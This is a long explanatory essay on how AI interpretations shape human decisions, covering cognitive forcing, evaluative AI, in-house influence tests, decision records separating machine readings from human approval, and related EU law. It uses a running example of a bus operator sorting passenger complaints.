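The format helped most when the AI's mistake was plausible, such as suggesting the law on incitement for a post that broke the law on hate speech. These mistakes are the closest thing in the experiment to a defensible alternative reading. But people who saw several provisions didn't explain their choices better in writing. If the same is true of bus managers, an operator that judges them by their written reasons might not notice that they had compared two readings.

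The arguments in the experiment also varied in quality. When the AI was wrong, the researchers gave its favoured provision stronger arguments and played down the others, some of which had only placeholder text. It is encouraging that the format worked anyway, because a model that favours one reading would probably write a better case for it. But nobody in the experiment saw the best case for each provision.

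Getting different readings from one model can also be hard. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) found that asking a model for several estimates does not reliably remove its biases. If the bus manager asks for three readings, the model might offer late buses, an unreliable timetable and long waits, which are much the same reading in different words. The manager could instead ask for readings that would lead to different purchases.

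Presenting several views can also put more pressure on people's judgement. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda, describes an experiment in which several AI agents with distinct stances shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did, especially among younger and less educated users. The agenda interprets this as a sign that several agents can broaden the range of views people meet, but it could equally mean that several agents are more persuasive. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with advice from several AIs, measures reliance by how often people follow the majority of the panel. If two of a model's three readings favour buses, the manager may likewise treat them as two votes to one, even though the same model wrote all three.

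### Evidence for and against the person's own idea

The person can also start with an idea and ask the machine to test it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls this approach *evaluative AI* and introduces it by contrasting two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you the evidence for and against that option and any alternatives you mention, and rarely offers an opinion.

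Miller argues that most decision tools resemble Bluster and give people the wrong task. A doctor who receives a machine's diagnosis has to work out why the machine produced it and whether to trust it, rather than what is causing the symptoms. Miller cites research suggesting that experts quickly come up with a few likely explanations and then look for evidence for or against each one. A recommendation can interrupt this process by fixing their attention on one explanation.

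In the bus example, the manager might write, "I think the main problem is lateness." A good reply would cite the 110 complaints about late buses as evidence for the idea and the 50 mixed complaints as a reason to doubt it.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version based on the *weight of evidence*, which is usually the logarithm of a ratio:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability if it is false)

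With logarithms to base 2, evidence that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false has a weight of +1, and evidence half as likely has a weight of −1. People who saw evidence for and against hypotheses made more accurate decisions and relied on the machine less than people who received recommendations, but were slightly more likely to rely on it too little.

In a later experiment, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a particular theme was present in 16-word puzzles. Some had no AI, some saw recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present.

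Benk and Miller measured this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how readily they say yes. Let *H* be the share of real themes that a person accepts, *F* the share of false themes that they accept, and *Z* the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

sensitivity = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

threshold = −½ × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

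A hypothetical person who accepts 50% of real themes and 7% of false ones has a threshold of about 0.74. In the experiment, recommendations with an explanation lowered the threshold by 0.34. If this person's threshold fell by the same amount and their sensitivity didn't change, they would accept about 63% of real themes and 13% of false ones, nearly twice as many false themes as before.

Recommendations without an explanation lowered the threshold by 0.19. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a threshold that was not significantly different from that of people without AI, but they took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. Benk and Miller also report that experts were just as susceptible as novices, but their participants were lay people who differed in how much they knew about the task, so this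 is weak evidence about professionals.

Evaluative AI has two weaknesses for the bus manager. It needs an idea to test, and the manager may not have one yet. The manager also has to tell the model the idea, which may bias the reply, as similar cues did in experiments by Allen and Peterson and by Everett and colleagues. The manager could reduce this risk by asking for evidence on lateness and safety without revealing a preference.

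People may also not want the extra work. Miller reports that only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster, but the audience could prefer Prudence without doing that work. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation. Miller recommends the approach for fairly important decisions that come up rarely and leave time to think, which suits setting an annual budget better than sorting complaints every day.

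The approach is still at an early stage. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) sets out a long-term research agenda in which several models with different sources and styles of reasoning would debate the hypotheses. This might help a manager whose idea is too narrow, but it would also bring back the pressure that several voices can create.

### Making people stop and think

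*Cognitive forcing* means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. One version showed the AI's suggestion only if people clicked for it, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third made them decide before seeing it, then let them change their answer. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

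| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing recovered less than half of what people had lost by using the AI, and they would still have done much better without the AI. Forcing also didn't improve their overall results, probably because people rejected more good suggestions as well. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, the overall figures imply that people picked the right ingredient in about 67% of those cases with forcing and about 72% without it.

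The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so deciding first was not clearly better than a 30-second wait, which is much easier to add to a product.

The subject of a prompt may matter more than the pause it creates. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts shown alongside an AI's plan for a writing task. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most without increasing mental effort, though users thought a "what if" prompt was more helpful. For the bus manager, a useful question about assumptions would be "Which complaints could have gone under another heading?" A button that says "I have reviewed this summary" would slow the manager down without directing attention to the 50 mixed complaints.

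The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that studies how people make decisions, tested a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. The first group had no AI, and the second could click to chat with an assistant based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The third got the assistant's advice more directly. According to BIT's summary, these people saw advice by default, but according to its methods section, they had to send a message before they could answer. The fourth group had the same access as the third, but BIT told the assistant to help people reflect rather than give them answers.

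Participants faced scenarios that tend to produce well-known biases. In one, they had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned of a better room that was free. People were more likely to keep the hotel room if they had paid $300 for it than if they had paid $30, although the money was gone either way. In another, they imagined being a taxi driver who had just made a passenger miss a flight by taking the route that is usually more reliable. The table gives the size of each bias in percentage points, so a smaller number is better.

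| Bias | No AI | Assistant gave advice | Assistant asked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the worse room because of money already spent | 29 | 16 | 24 |
| Abandoning the better route after one bad trip | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| Avoiding a cheap subscription because of a pointless third option | 10 | 30 | 17 |

The people who were asked questions showed no statistically significant differences from those without AI. Direct advice significantly reduced the first two biases. It also helped in a version of the wheel-of-fortune experiment, where people estimated how many babies are born in the United States each day after seeing a number that BIT described as random. Changing this number from 100 to 50,000 raised the median estimate by about 24,000 without AI, but by about 2,000 with advice.

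The advice made the third bias worse. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included the print edition. Half of them also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription at the same high price, which makes the combined subscription look like a bargain. BIT's user testing suggests that the assistant could correctly explain that the decoy pushes people towards the combined subscription, and then recommend it anyway as "the most logical choice". When there was no decoy, it could wrongly describe the high price as an anchor and steer people towards the cheap option. Someone who saw only one of these answers might find it sensible, even though the two are inconsistent with each other.

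Questions did affect people's answers to a pair of moral problems. People considered whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five, either by switching a train to another track or by pushing a man off a bridge. Without AI, acceptance was about 71 points higher for switching the track than for pushing the man. With questions, the gap was about 56 points. BIT suggests that the questions made people notice what the two cases have in common. But more consistent answers aren't necessarily better, because a person can reasonably believe that pushing someone to his death is worse than diverting a train.

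Many participants dropped out, which weakens all of these results. Of those without AI, 94% finished the experiment, compared with 70% of those who received advice and 65% of those who were asked questions. People who left also differed from people who stayed, and BIT calculates that in the worst case some of the effects could shrink a great deal or reverse. The drop-out also matters in practice, because a manager who finds a reflective assistant tiresome can switch to one that just answers.

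### Balanced prompts and a second model

The procedures so far mostly change what the person does, but a procedure can also change the model's answer before anyone reads it. *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), from CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, describes a test of nine OpenAI models with 900 prompts each. The prompts presented the same financial information positively or negatively, as one might report that 90% of clients stayed or that 10% left. The framing changed the models' evaluations, most consistently for client retention and drawdown (how far an investment falls from its peak).

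Prompts that explained framing bias to the models did little to reduce it. Having a person rewrite the prompt to include both the positive and the negative perspective worked best. Having a second model look for biased prompts and restructure them was faster and also helped in most cases, but it did no better than the person.

CFA Institute concludes that human oversight is the most effective safeguard. But people in this test contributed by rewriting the question, so it isn't evidence that people who review a model's answer notice its framing. The test also measured only what the models wrote, not what investors decided after reading it.

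The bus manager could balance the prompt by asking, "What is the case for treating lateness as the main problem, and what is the case for treating safety as the main problem?" This works only if the manager already knows that safety is a serious candidate. A second model could help find candidates the manager hasn't thought of.

That second model shouldn't see the first one's answer. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), researchers had eight models grade pieces of work and sometimes included a score that supposedly came from an earlier evaluation. That score measurably affected seven of the eight models. In a test with categorical verdicts, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points, and agreement with wrong earlier verdicts rose by about 7. The main test used only 20 pieces of work, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

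The manager would therefore do better to give the second model the 200 complaints and the original question, let it sort them afresh, and compare the two results. If they differ, the manager has found a choice that affects the result, but agreement may only mean that the models share a bias, which is more likely if they come from the same developer. The manager could also ask the second model just to find another reasonable way of counting that would change which problem comes first, such as moving the 50 mixed complaints.

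### Testing the influence in-house

An organisation can measure how much a model influences its own staff, even on questions without a right answer, so it doesn't have to rely on trials of physicians and puzzle-solvers.

Suppose a large bus operator has complaints from 200 routes, and managers have to decide the main problem on each. The operator first has a model write an interpretation of each route's complaints, which nobody sees yet. On 100 randomly chosen routes, managers see the model's interpretation before they judge. On the other 100, they record their judgement before they see it. A colleague who doesn't know which routes were in which group then checks whether each judgement agrees with the model's interpretation.

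Say that managers agree with the model on 80 of the 100 routes where they saw its reading first, and on 62 of the 100 where they judged first. The calculation is then

difference = 0.80 − 0.62 = 0.18

standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 100 + 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.063

95% interval = 0.18 ± 1.96 × 0.063, or about 0.06 to 0.30.

Managers who saw the model's reading first agreed with it on 80% of routes. They would have agreed with it on about 62% anyway, so seeing it first raised agreement by an estimated 18 percentage points, though the data are compatible with anything from about 6 to 30. An operator that knew only the 80% might wrongly think that its managers were accepting whatever the model wrote.

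The operator has to choose the routes at random, because managers who chose for themselves might look first on the routes they found confusing. The calculation also treats the 200 judgements as independent, so if the same five managers made all of them, the real uncertainty would be larger.

The 18 points measure how much the model influenced managers, but not whether that influence was harmful. The result would be the same if the model had drawn attention to frightened passengers whom managers tend to overlook, or if it had obscured their fear by presenting their complaints as being about lateness. The operator can learn a little more from the direction of the influence. If the additional agreement comes almost entirely from routes where the model chose lateness, managers are probably abandoning other readings for that one, and the operator should check how the model handles mixed complaints.

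The same test can show whether a procedure works. The operator could add a group of routes where managers write down their own view before seeing the model's reading, then make a final decision. If their final decisions agreed with the model 71% of the time, the procedure would have removed half of the influence. But reliably detecting a difference between 71% and 80% would take about 350 routes in each group, so most organisations could detect only large effects.

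## Records that separate the machine's interpretation from the human's approval

An in-house test can show a bus operator how strongly a model influences its managers on average, but not what happened in a particular decision. If a passengers' group asks next year why the town got buses and no lamps, the operator will probably still have the 200 complaints, the model's summary and a signed order. Those records wouldn't show who decided to count the 50 mixed complaints as lateness, or whether anyone noticed that this was a choice.

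Several researchers have proposed recording the machine's interpretation and the person's acceptance of it as separate entries, each with an author and a time.

### Ten questions for a decision record

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) sets out a detailed version. Brandes, an independent researcher, is concerned with claims that nobody can settle by inspecting the object or mechanically applying an agreed rule, which include most underdetermined decisions. The record has to be true, and a reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, judge how far to rely on it, work it out again and challenge it.

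Brandes derives ten questions from these uses. Six cover what someone claimed, why the matter was open, what material the decision was based on, who decided, under which rule, and with what result. The other four cover what the result does not establish, what has to stay true for it to hold, whether someone could repeat the decision, and where to object. Brandes justifies each question by imagining a record without its answer and checking which use then fails.

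In one invented example, three people split two to one over whether to label a dataset item "medical device", and a model sides with the minority. The record lists the model's suggestion as evidence, next to the three votes. A separate entry names the reviewer who decided and the policy they applied.

A decision can be wrong even when it is well recorded. In another of Brandes's examples, a system flags a change made to a clinical trial before enrolment began, under a rule that covers only changes made after that point. Anyone who checks the recorded dates against the rule will find the mistake.

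### The bus complaints, entry by entry

Brandes designed the format for decisions such as accepting a label or releasing an image. An interpretation of untidy data needs more room for alternatives and for the person's own reading. The manager's record might look like this:

| Entry | Who writes it | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The manager, with links to the complaints | 60 of the 200 complaints mention lateness only, 30 mention fear at the stop only, 50 mention both and 60 mention neither |
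| The model's reading | The model, with its version, the prompt and the time | Passengers are mainly unhappy about late buses, by 110 to 30 |
| The rule behind it | The model, checked by the manager | A complaint that mentions both problems goes under lateness |
| Alternatives | A colleague or a second model | With those complaints under safety, safety leads by 80 to 60 |
| The manager's reading | The manager | There are three groups (60, 30 and 50), and neither problem clearly comes first |
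| Decision and reasons | The manager | A more reliable evening service at the worst stops, because it would shorten the wait for the 50 who mention both. The 30 who mention only fear gain less |
| What would change it | The manager | Most of the 50 were waiting in daylight, or would be just as afraid during a short wait |

Another manager could have the same first four entries and then choose lamps, and that record would be no worse.

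Even the observations involve some interpretation. For example, someone had to decide whether a passenger who wrote "I stood there for forty minutes in the dark" was describing fear. Readers can check such decisions by following the links to the original complaints.

The entry should state the rule in a form that another person can apply. It isn't enough for the manager to ask the model why it chose that reading, since Gunsilius and colleagues found that an agent's account of its own choice can be wrong. A better check is to file the 50 complaints by the stated rule and see whether the result is 110 to 30.

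Naming the author of each entry also prevents a problem seen in the 2026 trial of expert analysts, who often repeated the agent's arguments in their written reasons without mentioning the agent. If the manager got the point about shorter waits from the model, the record should list the model as its source, even if the manager finds the point convincing.

The last entry gives the operator something to check later. It also helps test whether the manager endorses the decision, because a manager who can't think of anything that would change it may not have considered an alternative.

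### Why the entries can't wait

Suppose the manager reads only the figures 110 and 30 and orders buses. Six months later, a passengers' group objects. The manager rereads the file, finds the mixed complaints and writes that punctual buses would help both groups. This is a good reason, but it played no part in the decision, though the manager may come to remember it as the original one.

Brandes points out that a record written later may be accurate, but a reader can't distinguish it from a rationalisation. American courts address this problem by judging a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones.

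It is also hard to reconstruct what the model did, because the same prompt can produce a different reading the next time and the developer may have replaced the model by then. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which concerns descriptions of data that AI systems write and people correct, recommends a stricter procedure. The software would require a named reviewer, the versions of the model and prompt, and a reason for every human edit. People could add entries to the log but not change or delete them.

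Some systems protect old entries with a *hash*, a short code computed from an entry's contents. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a format for medical AI that stores the model's version, result and confidence, along with the hash of the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next one, so tampering is easy to detect. However, Solozobov lists no field for the clinician's own interpretation.

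Hashes also can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it, or that nobody left anything out. To check either, a reader needs evidence that the decision-maker doesn't control, such as the software supplier's own log of what the model wrote. A bus operator could manage with just two emails, if the manager sends a colleague a first view before opening the summary and then forwards the summary unedited. The emails would show the order of events fairly well.

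### Reporting the result under every reasonable rule

The manager's record contains one alternative, but there may be more. In *multiverse analysis*, researchers run an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. A *specification curve* arranges these results by size and marks which choices led to each.

Suppose 25 of the 60 complaints about lateness alone are repeats from passengers who had already complained. The manager now has a second choice, whether to count every complaint or only one per passenger. Combined with three rules for the mixed complaints, this gives six results. (Treating the mixed complaints as a separate group gives the same lead as counting them under both headings.)

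| Lateness's lead over safety | Mixed complaints go under | Repeat complaints |
|---|---|---|
| −45 | Safety | Left out |
| −20 | Safety | Counted |
| +5 | Both | Left out |
| +30 | Both | Counted |
| +55 | Lateness | Left out |
| +80 | Lateness | Counted |

Lateness leads in four of the six analyses, but that count shouldn't decide the question, because someone could change it by adding another version of either rule without learning anything new about the passengers. The table is more useful for showing that the rule for mixed complaints changes which problem comes first, while leaving out the repeats always reduces the lead by 25 but never changes the order. The manager should therefore spend time on the mixed complaints and not worry much about the repeats.

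AI agents make this kind of reporting much easier. Bertran and colleagues drew a specification curve from their agents' analyses of television news, with one point for each analysis and the choices behind it marked underneath. They recommend that researchers publish such a curve with any analysis by AI, and their exact prompts along with their code and data, because anyone can now generate many defensible analyses and report only the most convenient one.

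*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) looks for disagreement. A language model invents researchers who believe in a hypothesis, doubt it or have no stated view, and agents then analyse the data in each of these roles. The results from opposing roles overlapped substantially, but they supported a wide range of conclusions even after a review removed the analyses with major errors.

A multiverse contains only the alternatives that a person or model thought of. Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' choices into fixed categories, but *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 items they recovered didn't fit. In one case, a choice missing from the categories changed the conclusion. Bertran and colleagues also warn that models may share blind spots from their training data. If every agent assumes the bus complaints are about either lateness or safety, a thousand runs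 won't reveal that the real problem is one badly placed stop.

The same approach can work for questions without data. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model "Should we fear death?" The model answers that fearing death isn't useful, which replaces the question with an easier one. The paper's system instead presents a series of decisions, such as whether death is annihilation or a transition to something else. Users can change any decision, see how the answer changes, and trace two answers back to the decision where they diverged.

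An early decision for the bus manager might be whether a frightening wait for a late bus is mainly a problem with the bus or with the stop. In a study of 15 people working on philosophy, poetry or guidelines for AI behaviour, participants said the system helped them see the decisions behind an answer. This result is encouraging but self-reported. Those who wrote essays or guidelines also used the system after a more ordinary method, so some of the benefit may have come from thinking about the question twice.

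### Marking what a machine wrote

Provenance marking is a simpler measure that labels material by its origin. The Netherlands eScience Center (2026) describes the AI Declaration Format, a machine-readable file that records how AI was involved in a paper, dataset, program or other digital work. The bus operator's board could learn from such a declaration that a model had helped with a report. But unless the declaration went into detail, the board wouldn't learn that the model had also chosen the rule for mixed complaints.

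*Split the Labor* (2026) describes a system that extracts information about business deals from recorded conversations. It fills in only empty fields, so it never overwrites a person's entry. It also marks each value as machine-written and links every claim to its sources. A salesperson can therefore dispute one inference about why a deal fell through without rejecting the whole assessment.

A draft published through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) describes a log for legal work that records each time a professional reviews, approves, changes or rejects an AI's output. It defines "override coverage" as the share of outputs that a professional has reviewed. This measure can reveal that some outputs went unreviewed, but not that a review was careless, since a lawyer who approved all 200 outputs in ten minutes would still have 100% coverage.

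*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, would require the AI to justify every recommendation in a way that officers can trace to the underlying data. A person would also have to approve any recommendation that affects operations or weapons. Officers could check the evidence for the recommended action, but wouldn't necessarily see the case for a different one.

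Other military researchers doubt that formal approval is enough. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that automation bias, rationalisation and shorter decision times can undermine commanders' deliberation even when a person officially remains "in the loop". The INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, likewise holds that risk grows when human engagement weakens, and that greater machine autonomy alone doesn't increase it. It proposes that officers continuously interpret and shape a system's output instead of passively supervising it.

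Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover systems that rank courses of action for a commander. They blame this omission on the assumption that human judgement remains intact because the systems only shape decisions about force and don't carry them out.

Another approach is to save a model's answers so that people can examine them later. *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, by Nias, Aryal and colleagues, had people rate 240 answers on a five-point scale, including answers about whether to engage or avoid an approaching ship. The answers scored well for plausibility but averaged only 2.43 for how clearly they revealed their assumptions, sources or reasoning. The raters often disagreed, with agreement ranging from 0.04 to 0.23, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Saving the answers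 is useful, but reviewers may not agree on what was wrong with them.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stay aware of automation bias.

The article is part of Chapter III. A 2026 amendment postponed most of that chapter's high-risk obligations, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, states that the postponed obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. The Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review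 reports, and the Annex I products include medical devices and machinery.

Awareness may not help much, since warnings had little effect in the study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. A separate rule requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Solozobov notes that companies must keep these logs for at least six months. But even a complete event log may not include any alternative interpretations.

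Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. European regulators say in their guidelines that a company can't avoid this rule by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses the phrase "meaningful human involvement" for a similar test.

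In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally makes the final choice. The court came close to recognising that an earlier interpretation can determine a later decision.

Neither set of rules is likely to cover the bus complaints, because choosing between buses and lamps isn't a listed high-risk use or a decision about an individual. But if the operator had a model interpret complaints about one driver and then dismissed the driver, both could apply. For certain decisions of this kind, Article 86 of the AI Act would entitle the driver to an explanation of the AI's role. An operator that recorded the model's interpretation and the manager's separately could easily give that explanation.

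### Full forms with nothing in them

People may fill in a record without thinking. Brandes examined 25 real statements that online platforms had written to explain why they restricted a user's content or account. The form has a field for why the content broke the rule, but 18 of the statements didn't explain this in any free text, or 24 under a stricter reading. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. These figures show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because 23 of the statements came from a single day and a language model graded them, though Brandes checked its grades.

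Software can't reliably catch incomplete or false records. The original version of Brandes's format accepted a record in which all 19 fields for answering the ten questions were blank. Stricter checks rejected that record but accepted one in which Brandes had rewritten a dissenting vote as agreement.

Records can also change how people behave. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 professionals who work with algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 thought the changes were positive. But 23 said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping, and one described colleagues who altered data in bulk to meet their targets before an audit and changed it back afterwards. The survey covered record-keeping in general, so forms about a model's interpretation might work better or worse.

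An operator could reduce the risk by keeping full records only for decisions where a reasonable alternative rule would change the result. Each month, a colleague could then pick a few records at random and try to work out each decision from its record. Software can help by comparing records. Brandes found that the format's five original example records gave identical instructions for challenging five very different decisions, which someone reading only one record might have missed.

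### Who takes the blame

A record that names an approver makes it easy to blame that person. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army discussion site, describes a commander with 90 seconds to act on target recommendations from an AI that the commander did not build and cannot fully audit. The commander is still responsible. A detailed log could make the commander's position worse by proving that they had seen the recommendation.

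In *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters* (2024), written for the French data-protection authority's research lab, Barot observes that the more discretion people have, the more responsibility they bear. Barot concludes that the organisation using a system and the one that designed it should share responsibility for the resulting decisions.

The record can support this if it covers more than the signature. An operator could also record who chose the model, who wrote the prompt, how long the manager had to decide, and which alternatives the manager saw. If the manager had ten minutes and a summary with only two numbers, the record would be evidence against whoever arranged the work that way. An organisation that wants a scapegoat has little reason to keep those entries, so an outside body may have to require them.

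### Choosing from what the machine left

Even an honest record with correct names may describe a judgement that wasn't independent. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) gives an example from hiring. An AI ranks the applicants, people discuss those near the top in a meeting, and a manager picks one after interviews. The manager and the people in the meeting all exercise real judgement, but nobody considers the applicants the AI ranked too low. A log would still be correct to name the manager as the person who made the final choice.

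Labelling machine-written values doesn't solve this either, unless people use the labels. *Split the Labor* acknowledges that nobody has studied how its system's outputs affect decisions, so the labels might not change how people treat those values.

The bus manager's record has the same weakness. The three groups are the manager's own reading, but they use the model's two headings. The model also put 60 complaints under "other things", and the manager may never have looked at them. Suppose 12 of these are from wheelchair users who couldn't board, a problem that neither the model's reading nor the listed alternative includes. If the manager reads ten of the 60 at random, there is about a 91% chance of finding at least one of the 12.
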